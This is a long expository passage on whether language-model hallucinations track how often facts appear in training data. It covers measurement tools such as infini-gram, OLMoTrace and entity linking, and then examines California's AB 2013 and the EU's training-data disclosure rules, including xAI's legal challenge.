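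The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern between groups also holds within them. Data from Zhong and colleagues provide an example. The error rates below are for GPT-4o and count both false and missing names.

| Field | Mean citations per paper | Error rate | Correlation of citations with errors within the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 45.0 | 92.7% | −0.40 |
| Psychology | 39.2 | 90.7% | −0.41 |
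| Medicine | 32.8 | 90.6% | −0.45 |
| Chemistry | 31.3 | 95.5% | −0.32 |
| Computer science | 26.9 | 87.4% | −0.48 |
| Materials science | 26.0 | 97.1% | −0.23 |
| Mathematics | 25.4 | 90.1% | −0.36 |
| Physics | 24.9 | 85.0% | −0.38 |

Physics papers have the fewest citations on average and the lowest error rate. Across the eight fields, the rank correlation between citations and errors is about +0.45, which could easily be chance with so few fields. Within every field, the correlation is negative. The mean citations also describe all the papers in a field, while the error rates come from samples that Zhong and colleagues balanced across citation levels. Because of this balancing, citation counts can't explain much of physics' advantage over chemistry.

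Something other than citation counts must explain the difference between fields. Physicists and computer scientists often post free copies of their papers online, so a physics paper may appear more often in training data than a chemistry paper with the same number of citations. If so, coverage could still be the cause, and citation counts would be a bad way to compare coverage between fields.

Conventions within a subject can also change the number of false statements a model makes, even when it gives the correct answer equally often. When a paper had one author, the three models gave an average of 3.1 names in medicine, of which 2.9 were wrong, and 2.1 in mathematics, of which 1.9 were wrong. They named the real author equally often in both subjects, but gave about 50% more false names in medicine, where long author lists are normal.

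Facts also differ in how arbitrary they are. A model can often guess a river's country from its name, but knowing what an airway is doesn't help it work out the SNOMED code for one, 89187006. The last digit is calculated from the others and two more indicate the type of code, so the model has five digits to memorise. That takes about 17 bits, twice as many as a birthday. With equal coverage, we should expect more errors about codes than about birthdays, and more about birthdays than about rivers.

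In subjects that change quickly, old text can cause errors. Born and colleagues found that about 4% of the distinct codes models gave from memory were retired SNOMED codes. A retired code may appear more often in training data than its replacement, so extra coverage from before the change could make a model worse.

Finally, differences in how often models decline to answer can distort comparisons between subjects as well as between models. Suppose a model doesn't know 40% of the answers in both medicine and film. If it guesses on 20% of those questions in medicine and 90% in film, its hallucination rates will be 8% and 36%.

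Comparing facts within one subject with a single type of question avoids most of these problems. The results for Supreme Court cases and for authors within each field come closest to this design, and both favour the coverage view. The medical-code study also compares concepts within one subject, but its frequency measure is much further removed from the models' training data.

### What the proxies measure

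None of these studies counted facts in the training data of the models it tested. They relied on proxies, such as citation counts, a court's rank or a disorder's prominence. Zhong and colleagues made the most serious attempt to check a proxy. For each of about 6,000 papers, they searched two open text collections, including the 6.1-trillion-token one behind OLMo 2, for the exact title together with the first author.

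In the OLMo 2 collection, the average number of matches rose from 0.02 for papers with two citations or fewer to 661 for those with more than 4,096. But a few papers with very large counts account for much of this increase. In every band up to 4,096 citations, at least half of the papers had no matches. Capitalising the titles differently reduced the average in the top band from 661 to 18, so the search may have missed many papers that are in the data.

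The number of Google results did not distinguish ordinary papers any better. Before the researchers removed outliers, the least-cited papers had the highest average because one uncited paper, "Is this tragic or comic", produced 49 million results. After they removed the highest fifth of counts in each citation band, the average was about three results in every band up to 128 citations, and those bands contain almost 96% of all papers.

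Citation counts are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a paper is famous, but a poor guide to whether the training data mentions an ordinary paper once or twenty times. As with Wikipedia page views, fame also has other effects that these studies can't separate from repetition in the training data.

Most of the comparisons match what the coverage view predicts, so some link is likely. But coverage was inferred, not measured, so the comparisons can't establish how strong the link is. For example, they can't be used to estimate how many more mentions a district court case or a Kenyan election would need before a model described it correctly.

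## How well coverage can be measured when the training data is open

The studies of citations, court cases and countries had to infer coverage. But a few developers publish their training data, so researchers can count how often a name or phrase appears in it. This should be the best way to find out whether errors follow coverage. However, counting words doesn't necessarily measure how often a particular fact appears, so it isn't obvious how far access to the data would settle the question.

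### Models with public training data

Meta, Alibaba and other companies let anyone download some of their models, but not the text those models learned from. The best-known exception is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For its third generation, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute released the data for every stage of training, including a pretraining collection called Dolma 3. It also released versions of the models saved during training. Marin and Apertus are two other families with public data. Researchers still use older families such as Pythia, which dates from 2023 and was trained on the Pile. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) covers both Pythia and OLMo 3.

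With versions of a model saved during training, researchers can count what it had been trained on by a given point. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, whose pretraining data mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. The researchers asked models which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to name the country that appeared more often in their data. Later they tended to name whichever country came first (or last) in the question, and only after that did they learn to compare areas. When the researchers trained small models on text that mentioned every country about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker, which is good evidence that the imbalance in the data had caused it.

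In the same experiment, larger countries tended to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency. A model that always named the more frequently mentioned country would often be right without having learned any areas, so a link between counts and accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from those mentions.

### Counting a phrase in a trillion tokens

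Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. For the sentence "Dante left Florence and Florence exiled Dante", the program takes the text from each word to the end, sorts these endings alphabetically and stores only the position where each one starts.

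| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and Florence exiled Dante |
| 2 | 7 | Dante |
| 3 | 1 | Dante left Florence and Florence exiled Dante |
| 4 | 6 | exiled Dante |
| 5 | 3 | Florence and Florence exiled Dante |
| 6 | 5 | Florence exiled Dante |
| 7 | 2 | left Florence and Florence exiled Dante |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To count "Florence", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 5 and 6, so the word occurs twice. Only row 6 begins with "Florence exiled", so that phrase occurs once. Each check halves the number of rows left to search, so about 40 checks are enough to find the first or last matching row in a list of 1.4 trillion.

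For RedPajama, an open collection of that size, the index took two days to build on one machine with 128 processors and takes up about 10 terabytes of disk space. It returns the count of a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Counting how often two phrases appear together is harder than counting one. According to *Counting Clues* (2025), infini-gram accepts at most four alternative spellings in one clause, estimates the joint count if either phrase appears more than 500,000 times, and counts two phrases together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. A biography that names its subject only at the top and gives a birthplace 2,000 tokens later would therefore not count as a joint mention.

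### Matching outputs to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used the same kind of index to show users where a model's wording appears in its training data. The system works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, meaning those whose tokens are least likely to occur together by chance. It keeps one for every 20 tokens of the response.
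3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and response as a whole.

The system takes 4.5 seconds to match a typical response of about 450 tokens to text in the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. When the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the pages with the same wording and judge whether they are reliable.

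Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output. Exact matching is particularly weak for hallucinations, because a false sentence can consist entirely of phrases from true ones. For example, the invented title of Kalai's dissertation begins "Efficient Algorithms for", as many real titles do. The system can also miss a true source if its wording differs slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with renamed variables. The system worked well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke up the match.

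### One team, several names

Entity linking, which Kandpal and colleagues used to find relevant documents, avoids some of these problems. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) applied it to all of English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on the result. They started with the links Wikipedia's editors had added. A linking program then matched other names to entities by comparing the surrounding text with a description of each candidate. Another program matched phrases such as "the team" and "their" to the entities they referred to.

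One of their examples, a short passage about the American football player Josh Allen, shows why this matters. It refers to his team, the Buffalo Bills, six times: once by its full name, twice as "the Bills", once as "Buffalo", once as "the team" and once as "their". It also mentions the city of Buffalo twice. The table gives the results of simple text searches.

| Search for | Matches | Referring to the team | Referring to the city |
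|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffalo Bills" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Bills" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Buffalo" | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three added up | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Searching for the full name alone finds one of the six mentions. The three searches together return eight matches, which is too many, and six of those refer to the team. That six equals the true number of mentions only by coincidence, because the searches count the full name three times and miss "the team" and "their".

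In a test of 1,000 entities, entity linking found more correct passages than text searches did for 66% to 80% of them. More than 97% of the passages it returned were about the right entity, compared with 84% for an exact search for the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which passages were correct.

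The study of siblings and marriages by He and colleagues relied on text searches of this kind. They also searched version 1.7 of Dolma, which has about 2.6 trillion tokens, although OLMo 2 was trained on a later and larger mix. These errors probably matter little to their main result, because the frequent names had at least 100 times as many matches as the rare ones, but they would be a serious problem for anyone trying to separate facts seen once from facts seen ten times.

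The main obstacle to better counts is the amount of computation required. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight high-end graphics processors to link Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, the same eight processors would need more than 17 years to link OLMo 2's training data. A large developer could spread the work over thousands of processors, but most universities could not.

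### Whether counts predict individual errors

Zhang and colleagues tested RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that phrase counts separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models were trained on RedPajama, but neither was trained on all of it. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, put the collection at 1.2 trillion tokens, but trained the smaller model on 800 billion and the larger on 1 trillion. If they drew the text evenly and without repeats, a page that appears once in the collection had a one in three chance of being left out of the smaller model's training data, and a one in six chance for the larger. Zhang and colleagues also left the books out of their index for copyright reasons, though these made up only about 2% of the tokens.

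They used the question sets TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which test memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. For each question, they counted sequences of one to five tokens, as well as key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. On CoQA, the counts for the question had no measurable link to errors, which is unsurprising because the passage gives the model the answer.

They then trained simple classifiers to detect wrong answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that guessing would score 50%. The table shows the classifiers' best accuracy for the larger model in the main results, first using only the probability the model gave its own answer and then adding average phrase counts.

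| | Model's probability alone | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

Only the gain on NQ-Open is large, and it is also the least reliable. The scores are consistent with a test set of only about 33 questions per run, and they varied widely between runs. In the paper's example of how counts help, the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer, so the counts helped detect a formatting failure rather than a gap in knowledge. The second column also includes the probability the model gave to the question, so counts may not be responsible for the whole gain.

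These results could mean that coverage matters little, but there is good evidence that phrase counts measure it badly. In NQ-Open, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions appear nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens, including ordinary wording such as "asked king to send him". Researchers cannot tell from the absence of such a phrase whether the data contained the fact. Gottesman and colleagues found that the accuracy of their largest model followed the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed Wikipedia page views or mentions of either one.

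Yet counting names instead of phrases may not improve the prediction much. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped 1,000 two-step questions by how often the names in them appear in OLMo 2's pretraining data. Without web search or other help, the 7-billion-parameter model got 12.5% right when the names averaged 50 mentions or fewer and 25% right when they averaged more. Above 50 mentions, accuracy hardly changed. Ranking the questions by these groups gives an AUROC of about 0.60, the same as Zhang and colleagues got from phrases. As with the BLOOM figures, the AUROC can be low even when accuracy doubles.

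Min and colleagues also looked at pairs of names in 400 wrong answers, using GPT-5.2 to mark the hallucinated sentences. In about half of these sentences, the model had linked two names that never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the data. In most of the rest, the names did appear together but in a different relationship. For example, the data linked two men as director and actor, but the model called the actor the director's son. The researchers didn't report how often true sentences also link names that never appear together, so the test can't show how well a missing pair distinguishes false statements from true ones.

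A fairer comparison would use entity linking on RedPajama to count passages that contain both the subject and the correct answer, and repeat the test on the same questions and models. If accuracy still did not clearly rise with those counts, the first reading would be much stronger.

### What an accurate count still misses

Even a complete list of every mention would differ from what a model learned from, partly because of translation. A search for "Florence" misses the Italian "Firenze", and researchers can't simply add the two counts because a model might not carry a fact over from one language to the other.

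Counts can also be too low when training repeats a source, because an index may hold each document only once. OLMoTrace's index, for example, leaves out sources from the middle stage of OLMo 2's training that had already appeared in pretraining, so it shows a page once even if the model processed it in both stages.

Text written by other language models makes counts harder to interpret. If a developer has a model rewrite one encyclopedia article in 50 different ways, the versions may well help the new model recall the facts, since varied wording helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But they all depend on one source, and any error in it would appear in the training data 50 times. Like repeated pages, the rewritten versions would also distort an estimate of the singleton rate.

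Post-training data is easy to overlook because there is so little of it, but a search that leaves it out could miss the most relevant example. For OLMo 2, it comes to 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the total. Liu and colleagues found a word-for-word match in this data for one step in a correct solution to a competition problem, the calculation of how many ways there are to choose four things from ten.

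### The dates of the data

Developers often state a cutoff date, after which they collected no more training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether models' knowledge matches that date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicted best.

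Models trained on the Pile did best on versions of Wikipedia pages from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama includes a copy from March 2023, but models trained on it did best on versions from mid-2019. When the researchers searched RedPajama for documents similar to Wikipedia pages, more than 80% of the matches were to versions from before 2023. Web collections contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and the programs that remove duplicates had missed copies with small differences, such as extra spaces. Models trained on the Pile avoided this problem because its developers had repeated the March 2020 copy three times. A version of Pythia trained without those repeats did best on earlier versions of the pages.

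A later test, *LLMLagBench* (2025), estimates models' cutoffs by asking them about dated events. It places the effective cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, ten months before the date OpenAI declared. The model declined only 32% of questions about events after the estimated cutoff, so it attempted most of the questions it was least likely to answer correctly.

An outdated answer doesn't prove that the newer data is missing from a model's training set. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative units. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time, even for changes they had learned. One possible reason is that the training data contains far more text about the old units. Tests that rely on undated questions may therefore make a model's knowledge seem older than it is.

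Other researchers have little choice but to trust the developers. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, takes each model's cutoff date from the developer's documentation, or infers it from the release date if the developer gives none. For facts that change, even a correct cutoff date is not enough, because researchers would also need to know how many times the old fact and the new one were each stated in the training data.

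### From open models to closed ones

Some findings on models with open training data probably carry over to models without it. He et al. used their Dolma counts to predict the behaviour of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers haven't released their training data. Both models showed the same pattern as OLMo 2, recognising a marriage or sibling relationship more often when the frequent name came first.

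Min and colleagues used counts from OLMo 2's training data to decide when GPT-5-chat should look something up in Wikipedia. On one set of questions, GPT-5-chat got 59.7% right with this method, compared with 51.0% with the best alternative. They conclude that one large collection is a reliable proxy for others. But their method also worded its searches differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the counts. Repeating the test with the counts randomly shuffled would show how much of the gain came from them.

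Both studies require only that roughly the same names are common in the open and closed collections. That is likely, because Kandpal and colleagues found strong rank correlations between five collections. Exact counts are much less likely to match. A name mentioned five times in Dolma might not appear in OpenAI's data at all, or it might appear 200 times if OpenAI licensed an archive that mentions it and included that archive repeatedly.

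Model size also limits the comparison. The largest OLMo models have 32 billion parameters, and if larger models can learn rarer facts, a frontier model will need fewer mentions of a fact than OLMo does to learn it. Chan and colleagues found the same phases of learning, in the same order, in models with 163 million parameters and in OLMo 2 at 32 billion, although some phases were absent for some tasks and sizes. Open models are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect, such as whether accuracy rises with mentions, but not to how many mentions a closed model needs.

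## What developers must disclose, what they do disclose, and the dispute over it

Only the developer of a closed model can count how often a particular fact appeared in its training data. California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Both let developers give sizes as ranges, and neither requires them to state a figure for how much of the data covers any particular subject.

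### California's twelve items

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013, known as AB 2013, in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data online before they offer a generative AI system to Californians or substantially change one. The law covers free systems as well as paid ones, and reaches back to releases from 2022 onwards. It exempts only certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. The text, available in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items:

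1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
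10. the period of collection;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated from real examples.

The only quantity developers must disclose is the number of data points, which "may be in general ranges". The law doesn't define a data point or limit how wide a range can be. A developer with 10 billion web pages that average 1,000 tokens each could report 1 to 100 billion data points if it counted pages, or 1 to 100 trillion if it counted tokens, so two developers with identical data could publish figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

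The period of collection can also mislead. If a developer downloaded the parish church surveys from the earlier example in 2025, it would report 2025, although the newest survey dates from 1985. Even a recent copy of a source does not guarantee that a model's knowledge is up to date, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues found with RedPajama's copy of Wikipedia.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the June 2024 version of the bill required a "clear definition" of each category of data point, with its format and sample values. The final law requires only a description of the types of data points, which for unlabelled data means their "general characteristics". Sample values would at least have shown whether a developer was counting pages, sentences or tokens.

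### The EU's three size bands

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content for every general-purpose AI model, including the models behind the main chatbots. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training. For text, the developer ticks one of three size bands or gives an approximate size in another unit. The table shows where some of the collections discussed earlier would fall.

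| Band | Examples |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 billion tokens | The invented football and church corpus (20 million) |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | English Wikipedia (3.6 billion), RedPajama (1.2 trillion), the OLMo 2 data that OLMoTrace searches (4.6 trillion) |
| More than 10 trillion tokens | Anything larger, with no upper limit |

The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom, so a model trained only on Wikipedia would fall in the same band as one trained on more than a thousand times as much text. All 11 versions of Baichuan 2 that Li and colleagues compared would also fall in that band. The bands are therefore too wide for researchers to repeat even that simple comparison of total training data with hallucination.

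The size describes the data after the developer has prepared it but before training begins, so it doesn't show how many times the model processes each source. Developers can also leave out datasets that keep changing.

Developers must also describe the types of content in general terms. The form's examples for text include scientific text, press publications, legal documents and source code. These are kinds of writing rather than subjects, so "scientific text" could be mostly physics or mostly medicine. Developers also don't have to say how much of each type there is.

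The rules on naming sources are more demanding. A developer must list the top 10% of domain names, such as example.com, from which it collected web pages itself, ranked by how much content it took from each. It need not give the amounts. A developer that collected text from a million domains would list 100,000. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The other 90% of domains supplied the least text, and they probably include many of the local sites where a fact might appear only once.

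A separate rule covers free public datasets compiled by others, such as copies of the web from Common Crawl. The developer must name and link to any such dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used by the developer. This is one of the form's more useful requirements because researchers could download a named dataset and count facts in it. But a dataset can matter a lot and still fall below 3%. English Wikipedia, at 3.6 billion tokens, would pass the threshold only if the developer's public text datasets totaled less than 120 billion tokens.

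Licensed data gets the least scrutiny. The developer says whether it has commercial licences from rights holders and whether they cover text, images or something else. It doesn't have to name the archives or give their size.

Here is how the two rules compare on the five measures of coverage, with mixture weights added:

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | Number of data points, in ranges | One of three bands for text |
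| Text on a subject | Not required | Not required |
| Documents on a subject | Not required | Not required |
| Exposure count of a fact | Not required | Not required |
| Dates | Period of collection | Latest date of collection, and the period of the developer's own web collection |
| Mixture weights | Not required | Not required |

The European Commission lists scientific research among the purposes of the summary, but says that, to protect trade secrets, the EU form does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

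The AI Act's disclosure rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 don't need a training-data summary until August 2027.

### What the companies have published

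According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary for California covers its systems together and sorts the data by broad source: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The summary dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

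A list of sources like this doesn't show how the text divides between subjects. Public internet data contains football results, case law and medical advice, and partnerships could supply any of them. When one summary combines several systems, researchers also can't use it to tell whether a change in data explains why a newer model hallucinates less than an older one.

Anthropic has also published a summary under the California law, as noted in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law. Google and the other large developers also publish model cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a court brief supporting California, cites these cards as evidence that developers already publish this kind of information.

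The same brief quotes a less favourable finding from the 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford study. The "upstream" part of the assessment, which includes training data and computing power, was "the least transparent yet most heterogeneous". Companies disclosed less about this area than about any other the index measured, and they differed most from one another on it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it said it was withholding such details because of competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes this explanation alongside one from journalists who had examined training data and concluded that many companies don't document the contents of their data, even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material. If that is still true, some developers would have to analyse their data before they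 could publish anything more precise than a range.

### Grading the EU summaries

In January 2026, five months after the EU requirement took effect, the largest developers had apparently not complied. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. Enforcement was still more than six months away.

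The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as an EU summary. They assessed all five with 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave its name and, as a separate question, its contact details. Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores.

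They grouped the results under two headings. Transparency means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness means that people can find and understand the document.

| | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
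| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The published overall scores call for some caution because they don't match the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe, which is to average the scores for each section of the form. For usefulness, a plain average of the section scores gives SmolLM3 about 70% instead of 86%, and Bielik about 83% instead of 71%, which reverses their order. Phi-4 comes last either way. Its document left out whole sections, and the answer to a question about data sources was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

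More importantly, the scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not whether researchers could use the summary to study coverage. Bria got full marks for its sections on data sources because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little. Apertus got the best grades, but its training data is public, so researchers who want to count facts can search it directly.

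Bielik's summary came closest to describing the subjects its training data covers. Its developers said in an optional field that the data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A researcher could use this to choose questions on which the model should do relatively well. The largest developers could add similar details without revealing much about how they train their models.

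### The case against disclosure

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It makes three constitutional arguments.

The first concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and xAI argues that forcing it to publish a secret destroys its value. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company has employees sign confidentiality agreements and restricts access to the data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI objects to revealing the sources, sizes and types of its datasets. In a later brief, xAI added that even a partial account of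 its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

Research on training supports part of this argument. Gu and colleagues' experiments showed that the mix of training data can greatly change how much a model learns from it. A company that found a better mix through expensive experiments would lose some of its advantage by publishing it. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish the share of training that each source receives. The argument is stronger for the names of sources, because a rival that learned which archive xAI had bought could try to buy it too. The argument is weakest for a total size given as a broad range.

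California could have reduced this conflict by letting developers withhold real secrets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53, another Californian AI law, lets companies redact them from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision.

xAI's second argument is that the law is too vague. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives the complaint's example: a developer can't tell whether it may name "the Internet" as a source or has to mention, say, the Library of Congress. The law's wording adds to the uncertainty, because the summary must include the twelve items but is not "limited to" them. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had objected to this phrase before the bill passed.

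xAI's third argument is that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. xAI relies partly on a 2024 case in which X, Elon Musk's social media company, challenged another Californian disclosure law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, sided with X because the law would have made companies reveal their opinions on controversial kinds of content. xAI compares this to having to explain how its datasets serve its purposes and why it cleaned them.

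### The case for disclosure

California replies that the summaries consist of ordinary facts about a product. In its July 2026 brief, the state argues that they "will help consumers decide if they will use a generative AI model", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also says the information helps people judge where a system's biases and limitations come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

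If the courts accept that the summaries are commercial speech, they could apply a test that is easier for the state to meet, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. Under that test, a state can require a business to publish uncontroversial facts if they reasonably relate to a substantial public interest and the burden isn't excessive. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, argues for a relaxed standard in a brief that it summarises in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

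Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It also points out that xAI has already published a summary without suffering the economic devastation xAI predicted. But if a few broad categories satisfy the law, publishing them gives users little information as well as doing xAI little harm. Food labels in the United States list ingredients in order of weight, and AB 2013 doesn't require even that much detail about training data.

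One of the brief's examples is a model that predicts traffic badly at weekends because its training data covers only weekday commutes. This kind of coverage gap might cause a chatbot to hallucinate. Yet a developer could report "traffic measurements, 10 to 100 million, collected from January to December" without mentioning that weekends were missing. To find the gap, a user would need the number of measurements for each day of the week, which is a simple subject breakdown.

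### Whether hallucination was a reason for the law

The California Senate Judiciary Committee said that transparency about training data helps with "addressing hallucinations and other problematic outputs", and a later Senate analysis repeats the sentence. The committee doesn't explain how transparency would help, and the rest of its discussion of transparency is mainly about copyright, personal data, bias and public trust.

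The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mentions hallucination only by quoting these analyses. Beyond consumer protection, it discusses the law's benefits for public health, child safety and privacy. CAIDP argues more broadly that researchers can't judge whether a system is reliable without basic information about its data. Its most specific example is that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed text that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

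So the supporters assume a link between disclosure and hallucination but don't argue for it. The strongest argument would probably be about dates. If a summary gives March 2025 as the end of data collection, a user has good reason to distrust the model's unaided answers about anything later. Source names could also help a little. A lawyer might be more cautious with a model whose developer lists no legal databases, although the model could still have learned many cases from ordinary web pages.

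Lawmakers also overstated how much training data determines a model's outputs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) says that whether a system's outputs are useful and fair "depends entirely on the data used to train it". Even a complete account of GPT-5-mini's training data could not have predicted how many more wrong answers it gave when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. A disclosure law aimed at hallucination would also need to cover how often a model declines to answer.

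### Whether anyone can check a summary

AB 2013 contains no penalties and no procedure for checking what developers publish. California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and its justice department has asked for money to do so. The state can easily see whether a developer has posted a summary, but showing that a range in the summary is wrong would be much harder, because that requires access to the data or the developer's records.

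The EU has stronger powers, and its AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. The European Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they collected content from a particular website. This is voluntary, and the reply wouldn't show how often a fact appears on the site.

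Outsiders can check a model's stated cutoff date by asking it about events with known dates, as *LLMLagBench* does. They have no comparable test for the total size of the training data, because they can't tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on 12 trillion tokens or 40 trillion.

Industry groups, by contrast, opposed AB 2013 because they said it required too much. A coalition that included the trade association TechNet wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems. It argued that disclosures about other systems would burden businesses for "little to no benefit to the public". That limit could have deprived hallucination researchers of important disclosures, because a general chatbot might not count as high-risk even though people ask it about medicine, law and almost everything else.

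### Where the case stands

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. He treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is stricter than the test one side wanted and looser than the test the other wanted. He wrote that xAI had not shown it was likely to win with its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

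xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. Until the court rules, xAI and every other developer must continue to publish summaries.

At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The answer may matter more for hallucination research than what happens to the twelve items, because none of them measures how much data there is about a given subject. A state that wanted developers to publish subject breakdowns or singleton rates would need a new law, and companies could challenge it with the same three arguments. The vagueness argument would be easier to answer, because a law can define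 a singleton rate exactly, but a detailed subject breakdown might be harder to defend against the trade-secret argument, since it could show rivals where a company had concentrated its data collection.

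## Which disclosures would permit which tests

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish how often facts appear in their training data, although most experiments on hallucination measure or control this frequency. More detailed disclosures would let researchers run similar tests on the leading models, but they would also reveal more of what developers want to keep secret.

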